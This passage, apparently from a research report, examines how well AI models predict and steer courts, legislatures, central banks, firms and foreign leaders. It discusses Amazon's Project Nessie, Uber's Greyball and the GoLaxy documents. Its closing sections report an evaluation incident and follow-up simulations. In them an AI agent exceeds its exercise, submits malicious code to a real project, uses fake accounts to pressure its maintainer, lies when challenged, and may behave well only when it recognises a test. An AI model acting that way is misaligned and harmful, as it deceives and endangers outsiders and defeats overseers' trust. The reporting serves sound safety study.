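Suppose a diplomat uses such a model to choose the best argument for keeping a foreign leader out of a war. The results favour arguing that the war would fail when the sentence is left out, and stressing civilian deaths when it is included. The ranking of arguments, which matters most for steering, therefore depends on a sentence unrelated to the leader, and neither ranking is evidence of what a real leader cares about.

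There is little public research that could settle such questions. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, published in July, screened 79,954 records of research and found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Seven of those used stand-ins such as Diplomacy or Civilization-style games. They identify four weaknesses in existing evaluations:

- The settings are too simple, often with one or two measures of success and a fixed list of options.
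- Researchers lack shared public data, because states keep the records of real negotiations secret.
- Few tests cover trust, emotion and cultural sensitivity, which affect how negotiations turn out.
- Studies define success so differently that nobody can compare their results.

Pozniak and Sania screened mainly titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some papers. They also caution that governments or their suppliers may have classified evaluations. A military could therefore know much more than the public about how well its models work, or it could have bought a tool that nobody has tested properly.

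### When people trust a wrong model

Commanders can be overconfident even when their information is good. In another DARPA program from the same period as RAID, soldiers fought simulated battles with detailed sensor data on their screens. Kott and colleagues report that commanders thought their picture of the battle was more complete and accurate than it was. They interpreted the available information correctly only about 60 percent of the time. When they overestimated the threat, they slowed down to gather more information, and when they underestimated it, they ran into the enemy unprepared.

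Discussion did not reliably correct these mistakes. In one experiment, three of seven discussions improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a wrong interpretation.

Military planners can make similar errors when they predict what an enemy will do. According to the Marine Corps Association's *EMLCOA 2.0*, focus groups showed that planners often choose their own plan first and then write the enemy's "most likely course of action" as a reaction to it. *Assessing Assessments*, an article on the Royal Air Force's website, warns that once intelligence staff have made a prediction, they and the commander may look for evidence to support it. It adds that the British military does not know how good its predictions are.

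A model can make this worse if its output looks more insightful than it is. Kott and Ownby describe a test of CADET, a program that filled in the details of a plan a person had outlined, using stored rules about how an enemy might react. Nine officers graded battle plans without knowing whether people or CADET had written them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. CADET did not look ahead at all, but its plans seemed to anticipate enemy moves well in advance, and the officers never felt that the plans took too little account of the enemy. An LLM can also write a persuasive account of a foreign leader's thinking, so an expert's finding it convincing is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

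A leader who trusts a mistaken forecast can end up attacking when waiting would have been better. Suppose a country would suffer 40 units of damage if it struck first. If it waited, it would suffer 100 units if the enemy attacked and none otherwise. Striking first has lower expected damage only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 percent. If a model estimates that chance at 60 percent when it is really 20 percent, a leader who trusts the model will strike, and the country will suffer 40 units of damage instead of the 20 it would have suffered on average by waiting.

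A more doubtful leader might think there is a 50 percent chance that the model is useless, and that if it is, the risk of attack is 10 percent. The combined estimate is 35 percent, so this leader waits. The two leaders received the same forecast and differed only in how much they trusted it.

A false alarm can also be self-fulfilling. If one side puts its forces on alert because a model predicts an attack, the other side may see the alert as preparation for war and attack first. Accidents caused a similar problem in Payne's games, occurring in 18 of the 21. The models never sent their rivals a message identifying an escalation as accidental, and Payne found that the rivals treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

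Underestimating an opponent is also dangerous, and it is why Claude lost the standoff with GPT-5.2. An adversary who knows that a command predicts its actions from past behaviour could deliberately show restraint until attacking, a form of reflexive control. Kott and Ownby listed such deception among the problems RAID had to solve, since an enemy might use the software's pattern detector to deceive the side that relied on it.

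When several governments use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause failures across ministries and allies at once. An ally's agreement would then be weak evidence that a forecast is right, because the ally may have used the same model.

These risks remain even when people make the final decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed, in some form, to having people make any decision to launch a nuclear attack. But an LLM can still influence which options reach the leader and how likely each seems to succeed.

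Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing how well people, a model, and the two together perform limited tasks such as spotting signs of escalation. A command could also record every forecast before the outcome is known and later compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule. That would work for common events such as patrols and exercises, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide a track record. Courts, parliaments and central banks act far more often and publish the results, so researchers can test predictions of their decisions.

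## Predicting the decisions of courts, parliaments, central banks and firms

Many institutions are easy to predict most of the time. The US Federal Reserve leaves its interest rate unchanged at about two-thirds of its meetings, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will usually be right. A model's accuracy on past decisions means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a simple guess like this one.

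### The US Supreme Court

The Supreme Court mostly decides whether to overturn a lower court's ruling. The petitioner, the party asking it to do so, has historically won at least 66 percent of the time, according to Feldman, who writes about court statistics.

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2 percent of 28,000 cases and 71.9 percent of the more than 240,000 votes justices cast in them, over nearly two centuries. Over the past century, it beat a simple rule tuned with hindsight by nearly 5 percent.

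Blackman (2026) says on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that anyone can now get a far more accurate prediction by asking an AI agent, but he gives no figures. For *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases correctly. The court decides only about 60 argued cases a term, so chance could move the 82 percent figure by 10 points either way, but even 72 percent would beat 66 percent.

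A model can predict justices' votes well without learning anything about the law. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older algorithm that ignored the content of cases and predicted each justice's vote with 83 percent accuracy from the other eight votes and past voting patterns. The algorithm cannot forecast decisions, because nobody has the other eight votes beforehand, but its accuracy shows how much of the voting follows stable alliances.

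*Predicting the Court* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. It found that much of their accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court went on to resolve on narrow, technical grounds. An advocate who relied on these predictions might write a brief for one ideological bloc when a technical argument would have persuaded both blocs.

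A model can also predict most votes correctly and still get the outcome wrong. In a case decided five to four, a model that gets eight votes right but misses one of the majority will predict the wrong winner, and the vote it missed is the one an advocate most wants to influence.

*Facts & Fictions* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, comes closer to testing how a justice responds to an input. An LLM receives the facts of a case, the legal question and the oral argument so far, and predicts what a particular justice will say next. Because the prediction depends on what the advocate has just said, an advocate could try several answers on the simulator and compare the replies. But predicting a justice's questions is not the same as predicting their vote, an objection LexBlog raised when the advocate Neal Katyal described training an AI system on 25 years of justices'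 questions.

Predicting an outcome correctly does not require good legal reasoning either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used GPT 5.4 to forecast the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Its analyses had all the expected parts but little substance, and the researchers warn against treating accuracy as a measure of reasoning. A model with shallow reasoning might still rank two arguments correctly, but its accuracy in predicting outcomes is not evidence that it can.

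Most judges are also harder to model than Supreme Court justices. Each justice has left a large public record of opinions, questions and votes, but lower-court judges often have not, according to an article in the National Law Review.

### Votes in Congress and the European Parliament

A simple way to predict votes in a legislature is to assume that members vote with their party. If 95 of a chamber's 100 members do so on a typical vote, a model that gets 96 votes right is only slightly more accurate than this assumption, and may have identified only one of the five rebels. A lobbyist already knows how the loyal members will vote and needs to know who might break ranks, and why.

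*Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulated roll-call votes with LLMs. It built each legislator's profile from a sample of 20 earlier votes, then predicted whether they would vote for, vote against or abstain on later ones. It measured accuracy and also used a score that gives rare abstentions as much weight as the common choices, which makes it harder to do well by always predicting the usual vote. The method seemed to suit cases with little data, such as newly elected members. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used LLM personas to simulate votes in a parliament whose members answer to both a national party and a Europe-wide political group. A fair test there needs to compare the predictions with two simple guesses, that members vote with their national party and that they vote with their European group. The most informative votes are those where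 the two guesses differ.

A lobbyist could not learn from either exercise whether a new amendment or argument would change a vote. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) did add outside events to a simulated Senate Intelligence Committee and examined whether its members cooperated across party lines. But experts judged the result for believability, a weak form of validation that Larooij and Törnberg found in most work on artificial societies.

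### A simulated Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate. It has twelve voting members, meets about eight times a year and publishes every decision, so it is well suited to testing predictive models. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated its meetings with LLM agents. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.75 percent accuracy on the meetings of 2023 and 2024, or 15 of 16. Predicting no change at every meeting would have been correct for nine of them.

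Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, ran a much longer test. They represented each committee member with a copy of GPT-4o, which received the member's biography and recent speeches, economic data, news and a summary of regional conditions. Another step classified the speeches as hawkish (favouring higher rates), dovish (favouring lower rates) or dependent on the data, and gave recent speeches more weight. Each simulated member then gave a rate, a confidence level and a reason.

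The program treats this opinion as a bell curve centred on the preferred rate. For a confidence of c, between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is

σ = 25 × (1 − c) / c

in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A member with a confidence of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 6.25, and one with a confidence of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 25. Suppose a colleague argues for a rate 40 points higher, and both members treat the argument as a noisy signal with a standard deviation of 25. The confident member moves by about 2 points and the unsure one by 20.

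In the first round of the meeting, members discuss the economy without naming a rate, with junior members speaking first. In the second round, they say what rate they want. The chair proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members object, and puts it to a vote. If a majority dissents, the program uses the median of the members' preferred rates. The researchers set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members dissent about as often as real ones, so a realistic number of dissents is not evidence that the simulation works.

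The program was tested on 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The Taylor rule in the table is a standard formula that calculates an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

| Method | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Right direction, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Right direction, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
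| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 | 92% |
| Same opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 | 66% |

The simulated committee clearly beat both simple rules when the Federal Reserve changed its rate. In most of its largest errors, it moved the rate in the right direction but by too little. In 2022, for example, it raised the rate in half-point steps while the real committee used three-quarter-point steps. The comparison leaves out the forecasts implied by market prices, which are harder to beat. The simulated members' data also included the yield on two-year government bonds, which reflects what investors expect the committee to do.

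A formula applied to the same opinions was about as accurate as the simulated discussion, so the discussion added nothing to accuracy. In an earlier version, however, the simulated committee's error was 29 percent smaller than the formula's, according to *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a response by Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank. Conclusions about the effect of discussion can therefore depend on details of the program.

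The program also started each test from the real rate and the real previous statement, so its mistakes could not build up. Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was much lower without these inputs, which anyone planning several meetings ahead would not have. He adds that real committees also decide what to say about future policy, and their members do not all read the same information.

### When the model has already read the outcome

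An LLM asked to predict the outcome of a 2008 meeting may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of it. The LLM can then appear to predict the outcome when it is only remembering it, a problem called leakage. *Political Actor Agent* tested on later decisions than those used to build its profiles, but this does not prevent leakage if the LLM's training data covered the later decisions. Telling the LLM to ignore what it remembers may not prevent leakage either, because the memories can still influence its answer. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), which studies leakage in finance, lists prompts that bring out such memories, including one that begins "Recall what you know from your training data".

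Kazinnik and Sinclair checked for leakage by asking GPT-4o, with no economic data, what the committee had decided at each meeting. It gave the correct rate change for 97 percent of the meetings. They argue that the simulation did not rely on these memorized decisions, because nine of its ten largest errors were for meetings whose outcome GPT-4o had recalled correctly. They also point out that the simulation's average error was about the same for the 196 meetings before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) as for the 22 meetings afterwards (9.1).

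The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Federal Reserve changed its rate at only six of the 22, once by 50 basis points and five times by 25. Guessing "no change" every time would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points (175 / 22), less than the simulation's. Before the cutoff, the same guess would have given an average error of about 13.1, well above the simulation's 8.2. The simulation therefore had a lower average error than this guess only for the earlier meetings, which GPT-4o could have read about.

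This does not prove leakage. The simulation gives unrounded rates such as 3.65 percent, so it is slightly wrong at most meetings where the rate stays the same, while a guess of "no change" is exactly right. Over the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026, the simulation got the direction right 18 times and the "no change" guess 17 times. But there are too few recent changes to show that the simulation would predict them as well without memory of the outcomes.

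### Forecasts made before the meeting

A decision cannot leak into a forecast recorded before the decision is made. On April 10, 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts for the Federal Reserve's remaining meetings that year. The table uses the midpoint of the range the Federal Reserve sets for its rate.

| 2026 meeting | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error (basis points) | Error of "no change since April" |
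|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3.500 | 3.625 | 12.5 | 0 |
| June | 3.750 | 3.625 | 12.5 | 0 |
| July | 3.583 | 3.625 | 4.2 | 0 |
| September | 3.750 | 3.875 | 12.5 | 25 |
| October | 3.750 | 3.875 | 12.5 | 25 |

On average, the forecasts missed by 10.8 points and a prediction of "no change" missed by 10. The actual figures for the autumn come from two sources. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) records the rate rise in September, and *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee voted 10–2 in October to leave the rate unchanged.

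Five meetings are too few to judge the method. The April forecasts also assumed that a ceasefire with Iran would hold and inflation would ease. Kazinnik and Sinclair have since corrected the program, and the new version gets the direction right for April and June, but they ran it after those decisions. They planned to start freezing a forecast five to seven days before each meeting in July 2026 and storing it publicly beside the odds on two prediction markets, which would supply the missing comparison with the market.

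### Adding political pressure and weaker jobs data

The simulation is mainly meant to estimate what the committee would do under different conditions. Kazinnik and Sinclair's 2025 draft of *FOMC In Silico* did this for the July 2025 meeting, when the target range was 4.25 to 4.50 percent. To represent political pressure, the researchers biased the chair's proposal towards a lower rate and removed the chair's extra voting weight. They also reduced the penalty for dissenting in favour of lower rates and increased it for dissenting the other way, on the theory that members wanted to please a future chair. They then added a downward revision of the jobs figures, based on one the government published on August 1.

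| Scenario | Average simulated rate | Simulated meetings with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions | 4.42% | 0% |
| Political pressure | 4.38% | 88% |
| Political pressure and weaker jobs data | 4.30% | 74% |

The real committee left the range unchanged on July 30, with Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voting for a cut. The simulation of actual conditions predicted the rate correctly but missed both dissents. In the pressure scenario, the simulated Waller was usually the one who dissented, but the researchers had made him the most likely next chair, which gave him the strongest reason to vote for a cut. They also wrote the draft after the real vote.

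Kazinnik and Sinclair did not check either simulated change against a real one. The jobs revision came two days after the real meeting, and by the time the committee cut its rate in September, it also had more than six weeks of other news. Their results apply only to the simulated committee, although they concluded, according to the Reuters reporter Kihara, that the simulation "shows that the Federal Reserve is only partially insulated from politics".

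The 2026 version separates private pressure on the chair from public pressure that every member knows about. In a simulation of the July 2026 meeting, the president wanted a rate of 2.625 percent, one point below the current rate. Private pressure hardly changed the result, even when the chair proposed exactly what the president wanted, because most of the other members dissented, the proposal failed, and the program used the median instead. Public pressure produced a rate 9.7 basis points lower than private pressure did. A public demand for a one-point rise raised the rate by 11.5 basis points.

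The first result depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a failed proposal gives way to the median. Fewer than 6 percent of the votes that real members cast between 1978 and 2023 were dissents, and real members might accept a chair's proposal that they disliked. The second result may describe GPT-4o more than central bankers. Kazinnik and Sinclair think the public demand gave the simulated members a point to coordinate on, since it moved them about equally in both directions. But an LLM may drift towards any number that its prompt mentions. Putting the same number in the prompt with no political meaning would help to distinguish these explanations.

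The simulation's baseline was also inaccurate. Without any pressure, the simulated committee chose 3.81 percent for July, which counts as a rise under the paper's scoring. The real committee waited until September, when it raised the rate unanimously, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*. President Trump had been demanding a cut, according to the Associated Press report *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026). The rise despite his demand doesn't refute the simulation, because an effect of 10 basis points could easily disappear when the committee moves in steps of 25.

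The largest simulated effect came from changing who sits on the committee. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, the researchers replaced four of the twelve members with former officials known for favouring high rates, and separately with former officials known for favouring low ones. After four meetings, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. Replacing Jerome Powell with Kevin Warsh as chair changed almost nothing. But in an earlier version, the simulated Warsh had sided with the members who wanted cuts, which Kazinnik and Sinclair now attribute to how that version represented him. Anyone using the simulation to decide whom to lobby or appoint would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions.

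### Firms

There is very little public evidence on how well AI systems predict how a company's executives, rivals or regulators will respond to a chosen action. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) comes closest in scale. It generated answers to a survey of chief financial officers and matched them with 6,075 real responses from the same firms and quarters between 2002 and 2025. The answers concern executives' expectations, which are associated with what firms later do. But the study does not test predictions of what an executive would do if a rival cut its prices or a supplier threatened to leave.

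Other studies bear less directly on predicting institutions' decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared LLMs with people in laboratory experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock. The LLMs reproduced the experimental effects better than the spread of people's choices. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how LLMs perform as chief executives, which is a different skill from predicting a real chief executive's decisions.

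A firm's own records could also mislead it. Suppose an airline's data show that a rival nearly always cuts fares within a week of the airline's cuts. A model trained on this data will predict the rival's fares well. But if both airlines cut fares when demand is weak, the rival may be reacting to demand, and might not follow a cut made in a busy month. The airline would then pass up a profitable fare cut because it wrongly expected the rival to match it.

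### Testing a response to something new

The tests on courts, legislatures and central banks have the same weakness as the airline's model. Nearly all of them score passive forecasts of decisions that followed from ordinary events, so a model can have an excellent record without predicting how an institution would respond to a new input.

Voting records also leave out much of what someone trying to steer an institution would want to know. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) found that forecasts of economic growth improved by 4 to 6 percent when they took into account disagreement that was voiced in the Federal Reserve's discussions but absent from the vote. Testing a model only on votes doesn't measure whether it can detect such disagreement, although a member whose doubts don't show in the vote may be the easiest to persuade. The minutes appear three weeks after the meeting,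 too late to help anyone influence that decision.

Natural experiments, in which circumstances vary for reasons unrelated to the decision, could test some predictions about the effects of interventions. Four of the votes on the Federal Reserve's committee rotate among regional bank presidents on a fixed schedule, so researchers could compare the simulated effect of changing members with what happens after each rotation. The comparison would be imperfect, because presidents without a vote still attend and argue. Economic reports also come out on dates fixed in advance, so whether a surprising jobs figure arrives just before or just after a meeting is largely chance. Some appeals courts assign judges at random, so researchers could test predictions about how different judges treat similar cases, though not about how one judge would respond to different arguments.

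Forecasters could also register conditional predictions, recording before an inflation report what the committee will do if the figure is high and what it will do if the figure is low. Each meeting would test only one of these predictions, but over many meetings the record would show how well the model predicts the committee's response to news. Live tests need safeguards because an agent with web access can copy other people's forecasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) checked for this by comparing daily changes in LLM agents' estimates of economic statistics with changes in the Bloomberg and Federal Reserve figures, and found little correlation. A public forecast might also affect the decision it predicts.

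Small effects would take years to confirm. Suppose that a president's public demands lower the interest rate by 10 basis points, and that a good model's forecasts otherwise have a root-mean-square error of about 13 basis points, as Kazinnik and Sinclair's do. Researchers would need about 28 meetings with a demand and 28 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Those 56 meetings would take seven years, and presidents would have to make their demands at random.

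Someone who deals with an institution thousands of times a year could learn much faster. A company that files large numbers of patent applications or insurance claims could vary the wording at random and record which versions succeed. It would then have the evidence that public research lacks and would not be obliged to publish it.

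## Deployed systems that predicted rivals, officials or maintainers

Amazon learned how other stores respond to its prices by changing its prices and watching what those stores did, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In September 2023 the FTC and more than a dozen state attorneys general sued Amazon, alleging that it operates an illegal monopoly. Part of their complaint concerns a pricing program internally code-named Project Nessie. No court has yet decided whether the FTC's account is right, but few public cases describe in such detail how a company modelled other institutions and acted on the model.

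### How Project Nessie chose which prices to raise

This began in the early 2010s, according to the complaint as summarized in ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*, when Amazon discovered that other retailers reliably matched its price on certain products and raised their prices when it raised its own. Amazon had started testing whether they tracked its prices in 2010, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Courthouse News reports that the FTC claims other stores' pricing algorithms copied Amazon's prices.

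GeekWire quotes the complaint on what Nessie then did, and The Verge (2023) adds what happened when rivals did not follow. Together they describe this loop:

1. Nessie picked out products for which it predicted that other stores would follow a price increase.
2. It raised Amazon's price for those products.
3. It monitored whether other retailers, such as Target, raised theirs.
4. If they did, it kept the higher price.
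5. If they did not, it put the old price back.

The first step requires an interventional prediction. Past prices alone could have misled Amazon, as in the airline example, because two stores may raise prices together when a supplier charges both more. Amazon could avoid that mistake by raising a price itself and seeing which stores followed.

The last step makes the prediction less important. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units of a product a day at $20, and each costs it $15, for a daily profit of $500. It raises the price to $21. Until the rival follows, Amazon sells only 70 units a day and makes $420, or $80 less than before. Once the rival follows, Amazon sells 97 units a day and makes $582, or $82 more than before. If Amazon waits three days for the rival to respond, each attempt costs $240. If the rival then matches the higher price for 60 days, Amazon gains $4,920. Amazon comes out ahead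 even if the rival follows only one time in twenty.

These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever a failed attempt at steering is easy to undo. A general who lures an enemy into attacking cannot undo the attack, and so needs a much better model of the enemy.

### What Amazon gained

Publishers Weekly (2023) reports Amazon's own estimates of the program's profits, which the FTC obtained. In 2018 Amazon estimated that the program contributed $334 million to its yearly profits. Books accounted for almost $57 million of that, and 12 other kinds of product brought in $10 million or more each. Amazon called the program "an incredible success" and estimated that it produced more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 through 2018.

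These estimates of steering gain depend on how Amazon calculated what it would have earned without the program. A team also has a reason to report that its own project works, and the FTC has a reason to repeat a large number. But a company could make such an estimate quite accurately if it raised prices on some products and left similar ones alone.

The figures are also weak evidence about adaptation. A billion dollars over three years averages about $333 million a year, almost the same as the estimate for 2018, so the gain does not seem to have faded by the third year. But Amazon could have made up for lost gains on some products by adding others.

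Rivals may have had little reason to adapt, since a store that follows a price increase earns more on each sale and has little to gain from working out why Amazon raised its price. Customers paid for the increase but could not see what Amazon would otherwise have charged. Amazon's performative power over the other stores would have come largely from their decision to copy its price increases.

Unlike the other stores, the FTC had a reason to object. According to the complaint, Amazon turned Nessie off during periods of heightened outside scrutiny and then back on. If so, Amazon was also predicting how regulators and the press would respond, and an investigator who studied its prices while Nessie was off would have found nothing unusual.

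### Amazon's answer and the trial

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. He said Amazon used the tool to stop its price matching from setting unsustainably low prices. According to Amazon, the project ran for a few years on a subset of products, did not work as intended and was scrapped years before the lawsuit. The FTC says Amazon used Nessie from 2014 to 2019.

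A program built for either purpose might follow the same steps. If two stores automatically match each other's discounts, a price can fall below cost, and one store can try to reverse this by raising its price and seeing whether the other follows. Comparing the prices with Amazon's costs can help distinguish the two accounts. According to Courthouse News, the FTC says Amazon raised prices on products it was already selling at a profit. If the trial evidence confirms this, Amazon's explanation can account for only some of the increases. Amazon's statement that the tool failed is also hard to reconcile with the description "an incredible success", unless Nessie failed to prevent very low prices but still raised profits.

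Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that a judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027. That date could slip. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep the March date, after a California judge called a January start for another Amazon trial unrealistic.

By the FTC's account, Amazon's staff built and directed Nessie to increase profits. The trading programs in simulated markets instead learned by trial and error that moving prices could be profitable.

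### Uber's Greyball

Uber used a much cruder model against city inspectors. In March 2017 Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times that Uber had used a tool called Greyball in several cities where its service was banned or restricted. Inspectors there would order a ride to fine the driver or impound the car. Uber tried to work out which customers were inspectors from signs such as opening the app often near government offices, or a payment card linked to a police credit union. It then showed the customers it suspected a fake version of the app, with cars that did not exist, or made sure that no driver picked them up.

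Uber only had to predict which customers were inspectors, because an inspector who cannot get a ride cannot collect evidence. Portland's transport bureau later found that in December 2014 Uber had tagged 17 accounts in the city, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber was therefore right about nearly everyone it tagged, but the figures do not show how many inspectors it missed or how many fines it avoided.

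Uber acknowledged the tool but said that Greyball protected drivers from people who meant to harm them, competitors, and opponents who worked with officials on secret stings. Within a week of the article, Uber said it would stop using the tool against local regulators. The US Justice Department later opened a criminal inquiry. The tactic worked only while officials did not know about it, and its exposure caused Uber much more trouble than a few impounded cars would have.

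### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents describe a more ambitious effort to model political figures. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in the New York Times about nearly 400 pages from GoLaxy, a Chinese company linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to them, the documents show that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also describe a system that follows public debate, profiles people and uses AI to produce messages suited to them, and refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan.

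GoLaxy denied targeting US officials and said that its products rely mainly on open-source data.

If the documents are genuine, they are good evidence that somebody wanted to build such a system and had collected material for it, but much weaker evidence that the system can steer anyone. A profile of a senator's votes, donors and opinions, like a digital twin, may not predict what would change the senator's mind. The published accounts don't compare people who received the company's messages with people who did not, so the messages' effect is unknown. Documents written to impress customers or officials may also describe what a company hopes to do as something it can already do.

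### An agent that put pressure on a software maintainer

People decided whom to steer in the three cases so far, but in July 2026 an AI agent decided this by itself during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security exercise on a simulated network. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

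In ten runs, an agent took actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first failed to solve the exercise by the permitted means. The instructions in some runs mistakenly prohibited the intended route, though AISI notes that agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then searched for a project from which the machine might download software, and chose one whose developers had no connection to the test.

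The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It made fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

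Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task. The agent was therefore steering people towards a goal it had been given, by a method its users did not choose. The case is not evidence that the agent had a goal of its own.

### What the agent expected of the maintainer

AISI has not published any probability that the agent assigned to the maintainer's approval, so nobody can score the agent's predictions as Payne scored those made by simulated leaders. But the agent's actions and reasoning give some indication of what it expected.

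The system seems to have expected approval to be more likely if several people appeared to want the change. It also seems to have expected the maintainer to become suspicious. After the public warning, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting over under a new identity, which would make sense only if it thought the old one had lost the maintainer's trust.

Mythos 5 was badly wrong about who the maintainer was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. When the researchers later asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, perhaps an automated account run by the test's designers. Its most common reason, given in 90 percent of answers, was that the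 project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 percent of answers, it argued circularly that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the agent to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

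The researchers also tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools in place of the internet, and added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

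An agent's answers about an institution may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do to that institution. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that an agent may draw on different habits from training when it answers a direct question than when it carries out a long task. A supervisor who relied on this agent's answers would have concluded that it understood the situation and could be trusted with it.

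### How common the behaviour was in simulations

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each scenario included a security exercise and outsiders whom the agent had no permission to attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one of these outsiders.

| Model | Maker | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
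|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the low figures for its newer models, but AISI cannot rule out that those models behaved well because they recognized that their behaviour was being tested. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

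These figures measure how willing the models were to attack, and provide little evidence of how well they could steer a person, because another language model played the outside world, including anyone the agent tried to persuade. The only evidence about real people comes from the incident itself, where the attempt failed. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being careful. A tired maintainer, or one who trusted the apparent supporters, might have accepted the change.

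### How cases come to light

People learned of these four cases through a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation, a leak and a disclosure by the organization that ran the test. The cases prove that such systems have been used, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens or how often it works.

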